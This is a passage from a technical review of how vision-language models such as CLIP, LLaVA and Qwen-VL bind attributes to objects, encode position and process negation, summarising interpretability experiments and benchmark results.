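Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is lenient. Strictly, "not a chair" is true of every picture without a chair, so its vector should have a similarity near 1 with all of theirs. No single vector can achieve that, because two pictures that are both very close to the same text vector must also be close to each other. This limits only systems that need high absolute scores. A system that only has to decide whether "not a chair" applies can use a threshold. *SpaceVLM* (2025) builds on the observation that CLIP's vectors for a concept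 such as "dog" occupy a compact region of the sphere, which a cosine threshold can separate from the rest. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also attributes CLIP's trouble with negation to the single vector, but looks for a negation direction already inside CLIP.

### Dual encoders that learned to bind

Small numerical examples show that suitable vectors exist, but they don't show whether training can find them. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training dual encoders from scratch. Each encoder was a transformer with about 20 million parameters that output one 512-number vector, and the score was cosine similarity, as in CLIP. One encoder received a scene, given as a sequence of tokens describing one or two objects rather than as a picture. The other received a query for either a single property, such as a colour, or a whole object.

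The researchers built the test scenes entirely from objects they had kept out of training. A model had to rank the objects in the scene above objects made by swapping their properties. With 400 possible objects, it needed to see about half of them in training to do this reliably. In the largest experiment, with 125,000 possible objects (three properties with 50 values each), accuracy was below chance when training covered 30% of the objects and nearly perfect when it covered 40%.

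Uselis and colleagues then tried to predict the scene vectors with simple formulas. One formula only added up a learned vector for each property value. It predicted which properties were present in new scenes, but not how they went together. The best formula added a product over all the property values of both objects:

$$f(s)\approx\sum_{i,k}u_{k,c_{ik}}+\prod_{i,k}v_{i,k,c_{ik}},$$

where $c_{ik}$ is the value of property $k$ for object $i$, and the product multiplies the vectors number by number. Across about 500 models, those that recognised new objects best were also the ones this formula fitted best. That is a correlation, and a formula that predicts a network's output needn't describe its internal steps. On pretrained CLIP, the same formula recovered the properties but almost none of the pairings.

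The results also held for encoders trained on simple pictures of coloured squares, each with a border of another colour, even when the pictures contained visual noise and overlapping squares.

These models are strong evidence that a single vector can support both recognising properties and binding them to objects. They don't show that CLIP's usual training would produce such vectors, because Uselis and colleagues included swapped objects among the wrong answers during training, and the training data covered a large share of all possible combinations.

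The models also do not meet all four conditions. They rank present properties above absent ones, which meets the first part of the content condition, and they distinguish swapped objects, which meets the core of the binding condition. Uselis and colleagues did not measure whether different versions of the same object stay close together, and their scenes involved no negation or spatial relations. The LLaVA model that Li and colleagues converted to output one vector can tell left from right, but it receives the question together with the image, which a dual encoder cannot do.

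### Limits that remain

A single vector represents a scene less well as the scene becomes more crowded. Kang and colleagues found that in COCO photographs with more than about six to eight labelled objects, CLIP's image vectors were no closer to the objects' names than the vectors of random noise images.

Nested phrases are even harder to represent, according to Lo, who studied codes that build a phrase level by level from products and sums. If every level combines two parts, the margin between a phrase and its swapped version is 1 with one level, 0.5 with two and 0.25 with three. The margin with three levels is below the noise threshold of about 0.44 that Lo's simulations use for 512 dimensions, so the third level is no longer readable. The proof for finite dimensions is still missing a step, and the limit applies only to this family of codes.

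Lo also considers a conflict between binding and paraphrase. "A red car and a blue dog" should be close to "a blue dog and a red car" but far from "a blue car and a red dog", although all three contain the same words. If the original and swapped captions each have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral list of those words, the distance between them can't exceed $2\sqrt{2\delta}$. In CLIP ViT-B/32, the distance between swapped captions averages 0.24, while this limit averages 0.94. The 18 text encoders Lo measured use only 25–35% of the available distance, so the limit isn't what constrains them today.

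### Keeping all the patch and token vectors

Kang and colleagues propose to stop compressing images and captions to one vector each. Their dense cosine similarity maps work as follows:

1. A frozen CLIP ViT-B/16 produces 197 image vectors, one for each patch plus the class token, and up to 30 text vectors, one for each token.
2. The cosine similarity of every text vector with every image vector gives a table of 30 rows and 197 columns.
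3. Words such as "left of" and "not" have no matching patch, so the method replaces their rows with fixed random numbers, always the same for a given word.
4. A small convolutional network, which receives only this table, turns it into a matching score.

The columns preserve where things are in the image, and the rows preserve the order of the words. Kang and colleagues trained the scoring network on about 20,000 examples, using either rendered scenes or COCO photographs. The training data targeted binding, position and negation, and included wrong captions for all three.

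| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Maps, rendered scenes | Maps, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: binding | 25.0% | 20.2% | 31.0% | 39.9% |
| ARO: attributes | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 68.1% |
| What'sUp: position | 25.0% | 30.5% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| NegBench: COCO photographs | 25.0% | 41.5% | 38.8% | 48.6% |

Position improves most, as expected, because the method keeps the patches in place. Binding on CLEVR remains poor, and the version trained on rendered scenes does slightly worse than CLIP on negation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained CLIP on swapped captions, and their model, which still uses one vector, scores 72.4% on ARO's attributes, higher than the maps.

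The gains show that CLIP's patch and token vectors contain information that its usual score doesn't use. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that in DINOv2, patch vectors hold far more binding information than the summary vector. But the gains don't test the proof, because the method changes the number of vectors, the scoring and the training data at once.

Kang and colleagues tried to separate these factors by training other systems on the same rendered scenes and testing them on What'sUp. A fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5%, and a small network that received CLIP's two final vectors scored 25.4%. They take this to confirm that one vector per input isn't enough. But a small transformer that received the full maps in place of the convolutional network scored only 29.4%, even though the maps contained the information. A low score can therefore mean that the scoring network failed to learn.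 Without the fixed rows for words like "left of", the convolutional network dropped from 62.6% to 48.6%.

The paper also predicts that re-projecting CLIP's vectors can't help. But Koishigarina and colleagues re-projected them with a matrix, which made CLIP bind familiar pairs in simple scenes.

To use the maps, a search engine would have to store 197 vectors per picture instead of one and run the scoring network for every combination of picture and query. The maps also make ordinary recognition worse, with accuracy at naming flower species falling from 67.7% to 43.7% when using the COCO-trained maps. On SugarCrepe's swapped objects, where captions are longer and more varied, a version that used GPT-4o-mini to simplify the captions scored 63.8%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP.

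## How do LLaVA-style models keep attributes with their objects?

In a LLaVA-style model, the image tokens for the patches an object covers usually encode both its colour and its shape. This makes binding easier than in a single vector, but the language model still has to pick out the right object's tokens from several hundred. Research on text-only language models first suggested how it might do this.

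### Binding IDs in text

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied two families of text-only models, LLaMA and Pythia. A typical passage states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer where Bob lives, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair a binding ID, an internal index that doesn't depend on which person or country is in the pair. It adds the ID to the vectors of both members:

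$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is the entity (Bob), $a$ is the attribute (Thailand) and $k$ is the pair's index. The $f$ terms encode the content and the $b$ terms encode the ID. To answer the question, the model looks for the attribute whose ID matches Bob's.

If IDs are added in this way, simple arithmetic should swap them. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's vector from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two IDs. They then added this difference to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand. In the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the IDs of the two people had the same effect. Swapping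 both the country and person IDs restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to 97–99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The IDs carry over fairly well from one task to another. In passages with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the model scored 71% on the task about capitals with IDs taken from a task about coloured shapes. It scored 88% with the task's own IDs and 31% with random vectors. The IDs also differ by degree, since the model confused pairs whose ID vectors were close together.

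Models also use other methods. Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model didn't use binding IDs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine language models, finds that retrieval by a pair's place in the list works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models supplement it with matching by content and direct pointers to the answer.

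### Position IDs in images

Assouel and colleagues found a visual counterpart in Qwen2-VL-7B. Their main task shows the model a picture and an incomplete description of it. For example, the picture has an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the text is "There is an orange triangle and a". The model should continue with "purple triangle". In their account, it does so in three steps:

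1. At the words "orange triangle", ID retrieval heads match the description to the image tokens and copy the object's position ID, a vector for where it is. These heads are mainly in layers 12–16.
2. At the last word, position ID heads in layers 18–21 work out the position ID of the object that is still missing from the description.
3. Feature retrieval heads in layers 21–27 use that ID as a query. They attend to the image tokens with a matching key and copy the colour and shape.

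The model's vectors change in this order. Around layer 19, the vectors at the last word from different pictures are most alike when the missing objects are in the same place. A few layers later, they are most alike when the missing objects have the same colour and shape. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* provides some independent support for the first step, since disabling the heads a model needs to name an object also makes it worse at locating that object.

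To find the heads, Assouel and colleagues patched each head's output at the last word, one head at a time, and calculated its causal mediation score. The second picture had either the same triangles in swapped places or a pink triangle where the purple one was. The table shows what the model should answer after the patch, depending on what the head's output carries.

| Second picture | Head carries a place | Head carries a colour |
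|---|---|---|
| Triangles exchanged | "orange" | "purple" |
| Purple triangle replaced by a pink one | "purple" | "pink" |

The top left cell is the most convincing test. Without a patch, the right answer is "purple" for both pictures. But the purple triangle is on the left in the second picture, so patching in a head that carries the triangle's position directs the later heads to the left side of the first picture, where they retrieve "orange".

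Attention patterns also fit this account. When the model is about to describe an object, the position ID heads attend mostly to the words for the previous object, and the feature retrieval heads attend mostly to the patches of the upcoming object.

### Exchanging two objects' keys

If feature retrieval heads find an object by its position ID, the ID must be in the keys of the object's image tokens. Assouel and colleagues tested this with pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid, where each object covered four tokens. For places $A$ and $B$, they calculated the average difference between the keys at the two places, $D_{A\to B}$, and changed the keys to

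$$K'_A=K_A+D_{A\to B},\qquad K'_B=K_B-D_{A\to B}.$$

They then asked the model for the colour of the shape at $A$. When they changed the keys in the layers with feature retrieval heads, the model gave the colour of the object at $B$ in 93–99% of cases. Changing the keys in the earlier layers, or in all layers at once, was far less effective.

Changing the image tokens' values instead of their keys in layers 5–15 also had a significant effect. This fits the first step, in which the word for a shape receives the object's position ID through those values.

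### More models and more realistic pictures

The 2026 version of the paper extends the analysis to seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, including LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. All seven show the same progression from place to features. The evidence for the first step is weaker than for the others. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the strongest ID retrieval head has a mediation score of only about 0.16, compared with about 3.5 for the strongest feature retrieval head. The first step may be spread across many heads.

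Assouel and colleagues also used 200 rendered pictures of two coloured animals in realistic surroundings. When they subtracted one animal's position ID and added the other's, every model named the wrong animal's colour more than 79% of the time, for every type of head. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried many strengths and numbers of heads and reported the combination that worked best.

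For ordinary photographs, the researchers didn't know which IDs a model would assign, so they used the order in which it listed the objects. They recorded the output of the position ID heads at the start of a list, averaged it over many photographs, and inserted the average where the model was about to name a second object. The models often repeated the first object. However, the inserted vector may have signalled the beginning of a list rather than a place, because it came from a point where the model had not yet named anything.

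In another experiment, the researchers took position IDs from the description task and added them while the models answered questions such as which colour is directly above a given object. Accuracy rose in the five models that had room to improve. The researchers added the correct object's ID, so the intervention supplied the result of the spatial reasoning. The improvement shows that the feature retrieval heads use the same IDs in both tasks, but not that the models can determine the right ID from a word like "above".

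In the Qwen models, an object's ID depends on its position relative to the other objects. An object in the centre of the picture had a different ID when it was at the upper left of a group of four than when it was at the lower right. This preference for relative position was less clear in LLaVA models. On the source of the IDs, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces ordering information mainly to the image encoder. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes related location vectors, called spatial IDs, at the words for objects.

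### Errors grow when objects share features

Before anyone had described these heads, *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) measured when binding fails. It took tasks from the psychology of vision and gave them to Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4V.

When the models had to detect a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 red circles. A large number of objects is therefore not enough to cause errors. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. This task is harder because every other object shares either its colour or its shape with the target, so the model has to detect the combination.

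People show the same contrast. They immediately notice a single green item among red ones, but they search for a combination of features by checking items one at a time. When they don't have time to check each item, they sometimes report illusory conjunctions, such as a red square in a display that contains a green square and a red circle.

Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects and counted the feature triplets in each scene. A feature triplet is three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features might report a yellow X. Errors increased with the number of triplets as well as with the number of objects.

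The models make errors like those of people looking in a hurry, but the test procedure is less comparable. In the search tasks, the models were prompted to describe each shape before answering, which gave them a chance to go through the objects one by one. Splitting a visual analogy puzzle into separate images raised GPT-4V's accuracy at listing all the objects' features from 85% to 100%, as one would expect if objects in the same image interfere with each other. But binding doesn't explain every failure. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly in both formats, yet solved only 56% of the puzzles in one image and 60% in separate images.

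Campbell and colleagues conclude from the errors that these models must represent scenes with reusable features such as "green" and "triangle", because a model with a dedicated detector for every combination would have no separate features to mix up. But detectors that also respond weakly to similar combinations could produce the same errors, so this argument needs evidence from the models' internal representations.

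### Repairing the errors

Assouel and colleagues looked for the source of these errors in the position IDs. They compared scenes where a three-by-three grid held all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes with scenes where each of the nine objects had a unique colour and a unique shape. When objects shared features, the model's vectors reflected position less clearly, both at the words for the objects already described and at the last word.

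The researchers then tried to repair the errors. In Qwen2-VL-7B, they replaced the layer 18 vector at the last word with an average from scenes that had distinct objects and had the missing object in the same place. In the 2026 version, they used four other models and replaced only the outputs of the position ID heads. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, repaired | Share of the gap closed |
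|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, nine objects | 99% | 89% | 94% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, sixteen objects | 79% | 59% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |

The models evidently retrieve more features correctly when they receive a better position ID, so some of the errors arise before feature retrieval. Assouel and colleagues describe the original ID as degraded, but the model might instead have selected a clear ID for the wrong object, perhaps because it failed to track which objects the text had already mentioned. A mixture of right and wrong IDs would also weaken the measured link with position, and supplying the right position would help in either case.

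At least half of the gap remains in almost every row. Either the inserted IDs are imperfect, or sharing features also disrupts the step that retrieves colours and shapes. LLaVA-1.5-7B can gain the least from this repair because its IDs come from scenes where it was right only 70% of the time.

### Concept vectors

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, looked for an earlier source of confusion, in the image tokens as they enter the language model. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each colour, they averaged the tokens that showed it in simple synthetic pictures and subtracted the average of all tokens:

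$$v_c=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_{\text{all}}}{\|\mu_c-\mu_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

They call $v_c$ a concept vector. To turn concept $A$ into concept $B$, they changed every image token $h$ to

$$h'=h-(h\cdot v_A)\,v_A+(h\cdot v_A)\,v_B.$$

This edit replaces however much of $A$ the token contains with the same amount of $B$, so tokens without $A$ hardly change. It made Qwen describe a blue rose when applied to a photograph of a red one.

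The researchers also built vectors for 36 whole objects, such as "red square". Their strict test for these vectors required the model to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unaffected. They compared the vectors with directions taken from trained probes.

| Change | Source of the vectors | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in 60 photographs | Averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
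| Colour in 60 photographs | Probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Whole object in synthetic scenes | Averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Whole object in synthetic scenes | Probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probes had mostly found directions that the models don't use. The probe vectors became more effective when reduced to the main directions in which they varied, and in InternVL they then worked better than the averages.

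The vectors for two whole objects are more similar if the objects share a colour or a shape, and it matters little which colour or shape it is. This internal evidence supports the argument from errors, because it suggests that the models combine reusable features. It also suggests that a model can represent a red square without a separate code for the pair, provided that "red" and "square" are present in the same tokens and the model can find those tokens by their position.

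### Does the geometry predict errors?

Savietto and colleagues asked the three models whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present among 2 to 40 coloured shapes. They grouped the pictures by how similar the target's concept vector was to that of its closest distractor. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with a correlation across groups of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. With very similar distractors, the models missed targets that were there and reported targets that weren't.

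These correlations are high partly because they compare group averages, which hide the variation between individual pictures. They may also add little to the earlier behavioural results, because the similarity of two concept vectors depends mostly on whether the objects share a colour or shape, which anyone could record without looking inside the model. A picture with more objects is also more likely to contain one that resembles the target, so some of the effect may come from the number of objects.

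A second task separates the model's geometry from the picture's properties more clearly. The models had to pick which of 4 to 12 coloured squares was closest to a target colour. Similarity between concept vectors predicted the models' confidence better than distance on a standard colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 compared with 0.60 to 0.66. It was hardly better than colour-wheel distance at predicting which square they would pick. The geometry therefore contains information about the models' uncertainty that the colours alone do not, but this task has no shapes to bind. Savietto and colleagues did not test whether making two concept vectors more or less similar changes binding errors.

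### Image training can change how a model handles text

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found that some vision-language models do better than the language models they come from on tasks without images. In one binding task, the text lists who lives where and who likes which food, and the question asks where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 63.5% over a range of text lengths, compared with 48.2% for Qwen3-8B. The difference was 5 points in the previous generation and almost zero in the one before that.

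To study how models keep attributes with their objects, researchers trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch. Its input text lists coloured shapes ("red circle, green triangle") and gives each shape a label ("the circle is item A"). The model then receives a colour and has to return the label of the shape with that colour. The researchers trained it with at most eight objects and tested it with more.

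After training on text alone, the model averaged 37.2% on the longer lists. The researchers then continued training it with pictures in place of the list of shapes, and later brought text back. Its score on the longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

Buzeta and colleagues used patching, attention knockout and probes to find out what had changed. The text-only model relied on positional binding:

1. The colour in the question finds the same colour in the list and copies its place, such as "second".
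2. Each shape in the list of labels finds the same shape in the first list and also copies its place.
3. The model returns the label whose place matches.

In this version, the model never combines "green" and "triangle" in one vector. The method fails on longer lists because the model has not learned to use places beyond the eighth.

After image training, the model used what the researchers call symbolic binding. It copied the colour into the vector for the shape, then matched by colour or by shape, depending on the image encoder and the random starting point. The researchers hypothesize that pictures cause the switch because an object can appear anywhere in them, which makes its position useless as a clue.

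The increase from 37.2% to 69.5% overstates what the pictures contributed, because image training also uses higher position numbers (a single picture can take up 196 tokens). To control for this, the researchers put meaningless tokens between the objects in text. The table gives average accuracy on lists longer than those in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 4.0 |
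| Text, then meaningless tokens | 57.5% | 6.8 |
| Text, then images, then text | 69.5% | 3.3 |
| The same, then meaningless tokens | 83.6% | 2.1 |

According to the paper's appendix, image training started from the model in the second row, so the fair baseline for 69.5% is 57.5%. With these standard errors, that 12-point difference is not well established. The 26-point difference between the second and last rows is stronger evidence that something in the later training helped.

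The images may not explain the difference between this model and the text-only models. Before it received any images, the model was trained on a simpler text task, returning the shape for a given colour or the colour for a given shape. This task directly rewards linking the two, and the appendix does not list it in the training for either text-only model. A natural control would be a model trained on this task but given no images.

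In the pretrained Qwen models, the ratio of symbolic (content-based) to positional signals is higher in Qwen3-VL (2.46) than in Qwen3 (1.82), as predicted. The differences are much smaller in the two older generations. These models differ in more than their exposure to images, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

### Is "symbolic" the right word?

The two groups use "symbolic" in almost opposite ways. Assouel and colleagues call a position ID symbol-like because it works as an index whatever the object looks like. Buzeta and colleagues call binding symbolic when the model matches content, and positional when the model finds an object's place and uses that place to fetch something else. By their definition, position IDs would be positional. The results don't contradict each other, because one set concerns places in a picture and the other concerns word order, but neither supports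 the other group's use of the term.

There is good evidence that the model uses position IDs in the same way whatever the object's content, much as a computer program uses a pointer or a variable. One average vector redirects retrieval for objects of different colours and shapes, and it works in more than one task.

A symbol in the stricter sense would also be discrete and arbitrary, and the researchers have not shown either property. Binding IDs in text become harder to tell apart as they get closer together. Position IDs in images seem to become less accurate when objects share features, even though the index is supposed to not depend on features. Position IDs are also not arbitrary, since they reflect where the object is. The term "content-independent index" therefore fits the findings better than "symbol".

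Overlapping objects could help show whether a model identifies objects by position or by an arbitrary symbol. In the synthetic scenes of Assouel and colleagues, every object has its own patches. A red ring around a blue disc has the same centre as the disc, so a model that identifies objects by position should confuse their colours more often than the colours of two separate shapes. A model that gave each object an arbitrary symbol would not have this problem, as long as its image tokens distinguished the ring from the disc.

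## What happens to "no" and "not" inside CLIP?

CLIP's final vector for a caption contains information about the words "no" and "not", but this information barely changes which pictures CLIP matches to the caption. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked COCO photographs by their similarity to phrases such as "a dog", then to negated versions such as "no dog". The two rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94.

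### Two tasks in NegBench

Many papers on this problem use NegBench. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, with about 79,000 test examples built from photographs, videos and chest X-rays. The benchmark has two main tasks.

The retrieval task adds a statement to a photograph's caption that an object is absent, choosing one that often appears with the things in the picture, such as a fork in a kitchen scene. The model has to rank the original photograph among its top five out of 5,000. CLIP ViT-B/32 did this for 54.8% of ordinary captions and 48.0% of negated ones. The drop is small, probably because a model can ignore the fork and still find the photograph from the rest of the caption. The drops were larger on pairs of generated images that differ by a single object. NegCLIP, the version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues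 trained on swapped captions, lost 23.0 points.

In the other task, the model chooses among four descriptions of a photograph. If the photograph shows a person and no fork, the right answer might be "There is a person but no fork," and the wrong ones "There is a fork but no person," "There is a fork," and "There is no person." Guessing would score 25%, and most models scored close to that. The best result was CLIP's 39% on COCO photographs. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, and neither did SigLIP.

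The average combines very different scores for affirmative and negated descriptions. On photographs from another collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description was affirmative and 3% when it was a negation. A score that far below chance means CLIP consistently prefers a wrong answer. A model that treated each description as a bag of concepts would do the same. Given a picture with a person and no motorbike, it would score "no person" above "no motorbike" because the picture contains a person. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake, choosing sentences that denied the presence of an object in the picture.

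Scores on this task are hard to compare between papers. An appendix to the NegBench paper gives CLIP's score on COCO as 16.3%, compared with 39% in the main text. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.4%. The scores may differ because NegBench has two versions, one with fixed sentence templates and one paraphrased by a language model.

### Denying what is there and noting what is absent

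*Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of negated caption. Presence-based negation denies something visible in the image, which makes the caption false. Absence-based negation correctly says that something is missing. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, "a lawn with no dog" is presence-based, and "a dog on a lawn with no ball" is absence-based.

Existing tests often cover only one of them. CC-Neg pairs each photograph with its true caption and a version that says one of the objects isn't there. The negated caption is always wrong, so a model can get a perfect score by avoiding any caption that contains "no", "not" or "without". Park and colleagues point out that a model that never sees the pictures can beat vision-language models on such tests. Their benchmark, NegRefCOCOg, has 440 expressions, each of which contains a negation and is true of one picture. The model has to choose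 between two regions that show the same kind of object, such as two refrigerators when the expression mentions one that is not open.

The distinction also matters for training. A truthful caption never denies an object that is in the picture, so a model can learn negation only from web captions that mention something absent. These are rare, since only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M contain any negation word, as noted earlier.

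### From "no" to the end of the caption

Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, traced negation through CLIP's text encoder. They used the 505 items in the existence part of the VALSE benchmark. Each item has a picture, a correct caption and an incorrect one called a foil. The two sentences might be "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". The negation is in the foil about half the time, so always choosing the sentence without "no" would be no better than guessing. CLIP chose correctly on 68.6% of items, compared with 50% for guessing.

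The method is a form of activation patching. For a picture of giraffes, it works as follows:

1. CLIP scores both sentences against the picture. The difference between the scores is $d=S_{\text{plain}}-S_{\text{negated}}$.
2. The researchers save the text encoder's vectors for the negated sentence at every layer $l$ and position $p$.
3. They run the plain sentence again and replace one of its vectors with the saved vector from the same layer and position. This gives a new score, $S^{*lp}_{\text{plain}}$.
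4. The causal tracing effect is the share of the original difference that this one vector reproduces:

$$\text{CTE}(l,p)=\frac{S_{\text{plain}}-S^{*lp}_{\text{plain}}}{d}.$$

If the plain sentence scores 26 and the negated one 22, then $d=4$. A patch that lowers the plain sentence's score to 23 has an effect of $3/4$, or 0.75. Quantmeyer and colleagues added "some" to plural sentences to keep the positions aligned, so that "no" replaces "some" and nothing else changes.

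In layers 0 to 3, almost all of the effect came from the position of "no". At layer 4, the effect dropped sharply at that position and moved to the last two, the full stop and the end-of-text token. It was split between these two through layer 7, with no single position reproducing more than 60% of it. From layer 8 on, the effect was concentrated at the end-of-text token. When the correct sentence contained the negation, the first word of the object's name also carried part of the effect up to the middle layers.

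CLIP's design guarantees where this path starts and ends. At layer 0 the two sentences differ in only one word, so patching that word must reproduce the whole difference, and at the last layer only the end-of-text vector counts. The transfer in between is the informative part, and evidence from the attention heads supports it. Only 8% of heads gave noticeably more attention to "no" than to "some". The most selective head, in layer 4, moved information from "no" to the full stop.

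These heads attended to "no" just as much when CLIP chose the wrong sentence as when it chose the right one. In every selective head, the correlation between attention to "no" and CLIP's score difference had an absolute value below 0.2. CLIP's failures are therefore unlikely to come from too little attention to the word. More likely causes are what the heads copy, how later layers use it, or the comparison with the picture. The picture does matter, since CLIP did better when the object was large. Its accuracy was 85% on items where the object filled at least a tenth of the image.

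The tracing results come from the 153 items that CLIP got right by a clear margin. In most of the other items, the two sentences scored almost the same, so there was little difference for a patch to reproduce. Quantmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to an ability this unreliable and can't explain why the same process succeeds on some items and fails on others.

### Detecting and steering negation

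*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* looked for a single direction that marks a caption as negated. A language model rewrote 4,000 COCO captions as negated ones, using varied wording. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the end-of-text vector at each layer to tell the original captions from the negated ones. At layer 4, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time in all three versions of CLIP tested. Quantmeyer and colleagues also found the handover at this layer.

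The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give a direction $W_{\text{dir}}$. To steer CLIP, the researchers changed the end-of-text vector $h^l$ in every layer of the text encoder:

$$h^l \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h^l+\alpha\,W_{\text{dir}}\,\|h^l\|.$$

The factor $\|h^l\|$ keeps the added vector in proportion to the original. With $\alpha=0.13$, the new vector is 87% of the old one plus a vector in the direction of negation. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the results worse.

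The main test, SimpleNeg, has 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. CLIP searches 25,000 COCO photographs for each query, and another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, judges whether the retrieved photograph fits the query and the unwanted thing is absent. Steering raised the share of queries with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%. The CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned on millions of negated captions scored 53.1%. Two smaller judge models scored the fine-tuned model slightly higher, so the two methods are about equal on this test.

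The gain is good evidence that the direction affects CLIP's output, although the paper doesn't compare this direction with a random one of the same length. The 99% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could reach it by detecting words such as "no" and "without", which appear in the negated captions but mostly not in the originals.

### Why the signal seldom changes a ranking

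Alshehri and colleagues measured what the word "not" does to CLIP's final caption vector. For each object category $X$, they subtracted the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X":

$$\Delta_X=v_{\text{not }X}-v_X.$$

This difference changes the similarities in the right direction. On average, it lowers the similarity with pictures that contain the object by 0.017 and raises the similarity with other pictures by 0.008. The next table adds these averages to invented similarities for "dog".

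| | Picture with a dog | Picture without a dog |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Effect of adding "not" | −0.017 | +0.008 |
| "not dog" | 0.233 | 0.208 |

If CLIP has to choose between the two captions, it picks the right one for each picture, because "dog" contributes equally to both captions' similarity scores and cancels out. But in a search for "not dog", the picture with the dog still comes first, because "not" closes only half of the 0.050 gap. The example shows how CLIP can score well above chance on VALSE and still fail at retrieval. In a retrieval test with "no X", a picture without the object outscored a picture with it only 11.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

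Alshehri and colleagues then split the vector for a negated phrase into a part along the object's vector and a remainder. When CLIP used the whole vector, a picture without the object outscored a picture with it 12% of the time. Making the remainder much stronger raised this to about 66%. The same treatment failed for "neither A nor B" because the remainder pointed towards pictures that contain the objects.

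### Which concept does the caption negate?

"A kitchen with a table but no fridge" and "a kitchen with a fridge but no table" are both negated captions, so the classifier gives them the same label. To retrieve the right kitchens, CLIP also has to represent which noun the "no" belongs to, which is a binding problem like the one with colours and shapes.

A shared direction can't provide that information by itself. Adding one fixed vector to the final vectors of both captions changes a given picture's score by the same amount for both, so it can't penalize only fridges in one search and only tables in the other. Steering in earlier layers is more flexible because later layers can combine the added vector with the rest of the caption. The improvement on SimpleNeg may depend on this interaction, but the experiment doesn't test whether it does.

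Some evidence suggests that CLIP's vectors specify the negated concept. The differences $\Delta_X$ for different objects have an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so they are similar but not identical. Alshehri and colleagues also swapped the remainders between objects, for example using the one from "no dog" to rank pictures for "no cat". With the phrase's own remainder, a picture without the object ranked above one with it 65% of the time on average. With another object's remainder, this fell to 51%, about chance. The part of the remainder that helps rank the pictures is therefore specific to the object. However, each phrase names only one object, so this didn't test whether CLIP applies negation to the right noun when there are two.

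ConCLIP learned to detect negation but little about what is being negated. It was trained with negated captions as wrong answers, and it scores 99.7% on CC-Neg. Alhamoud and colleagues compared its vectors for 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences about each of several objects. ConCLIP separated the two groups clearly, but it put all the negated sentences close to a single point, whatever object they mentioned. In a search for a kitchen with no fridge, it returned pictures of a toilet. This makes sense because, if negated captions are always wrong in training, the model can move them all away from the pictures without keeping track of which object they negate.

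### Fine-tuning on negated captions

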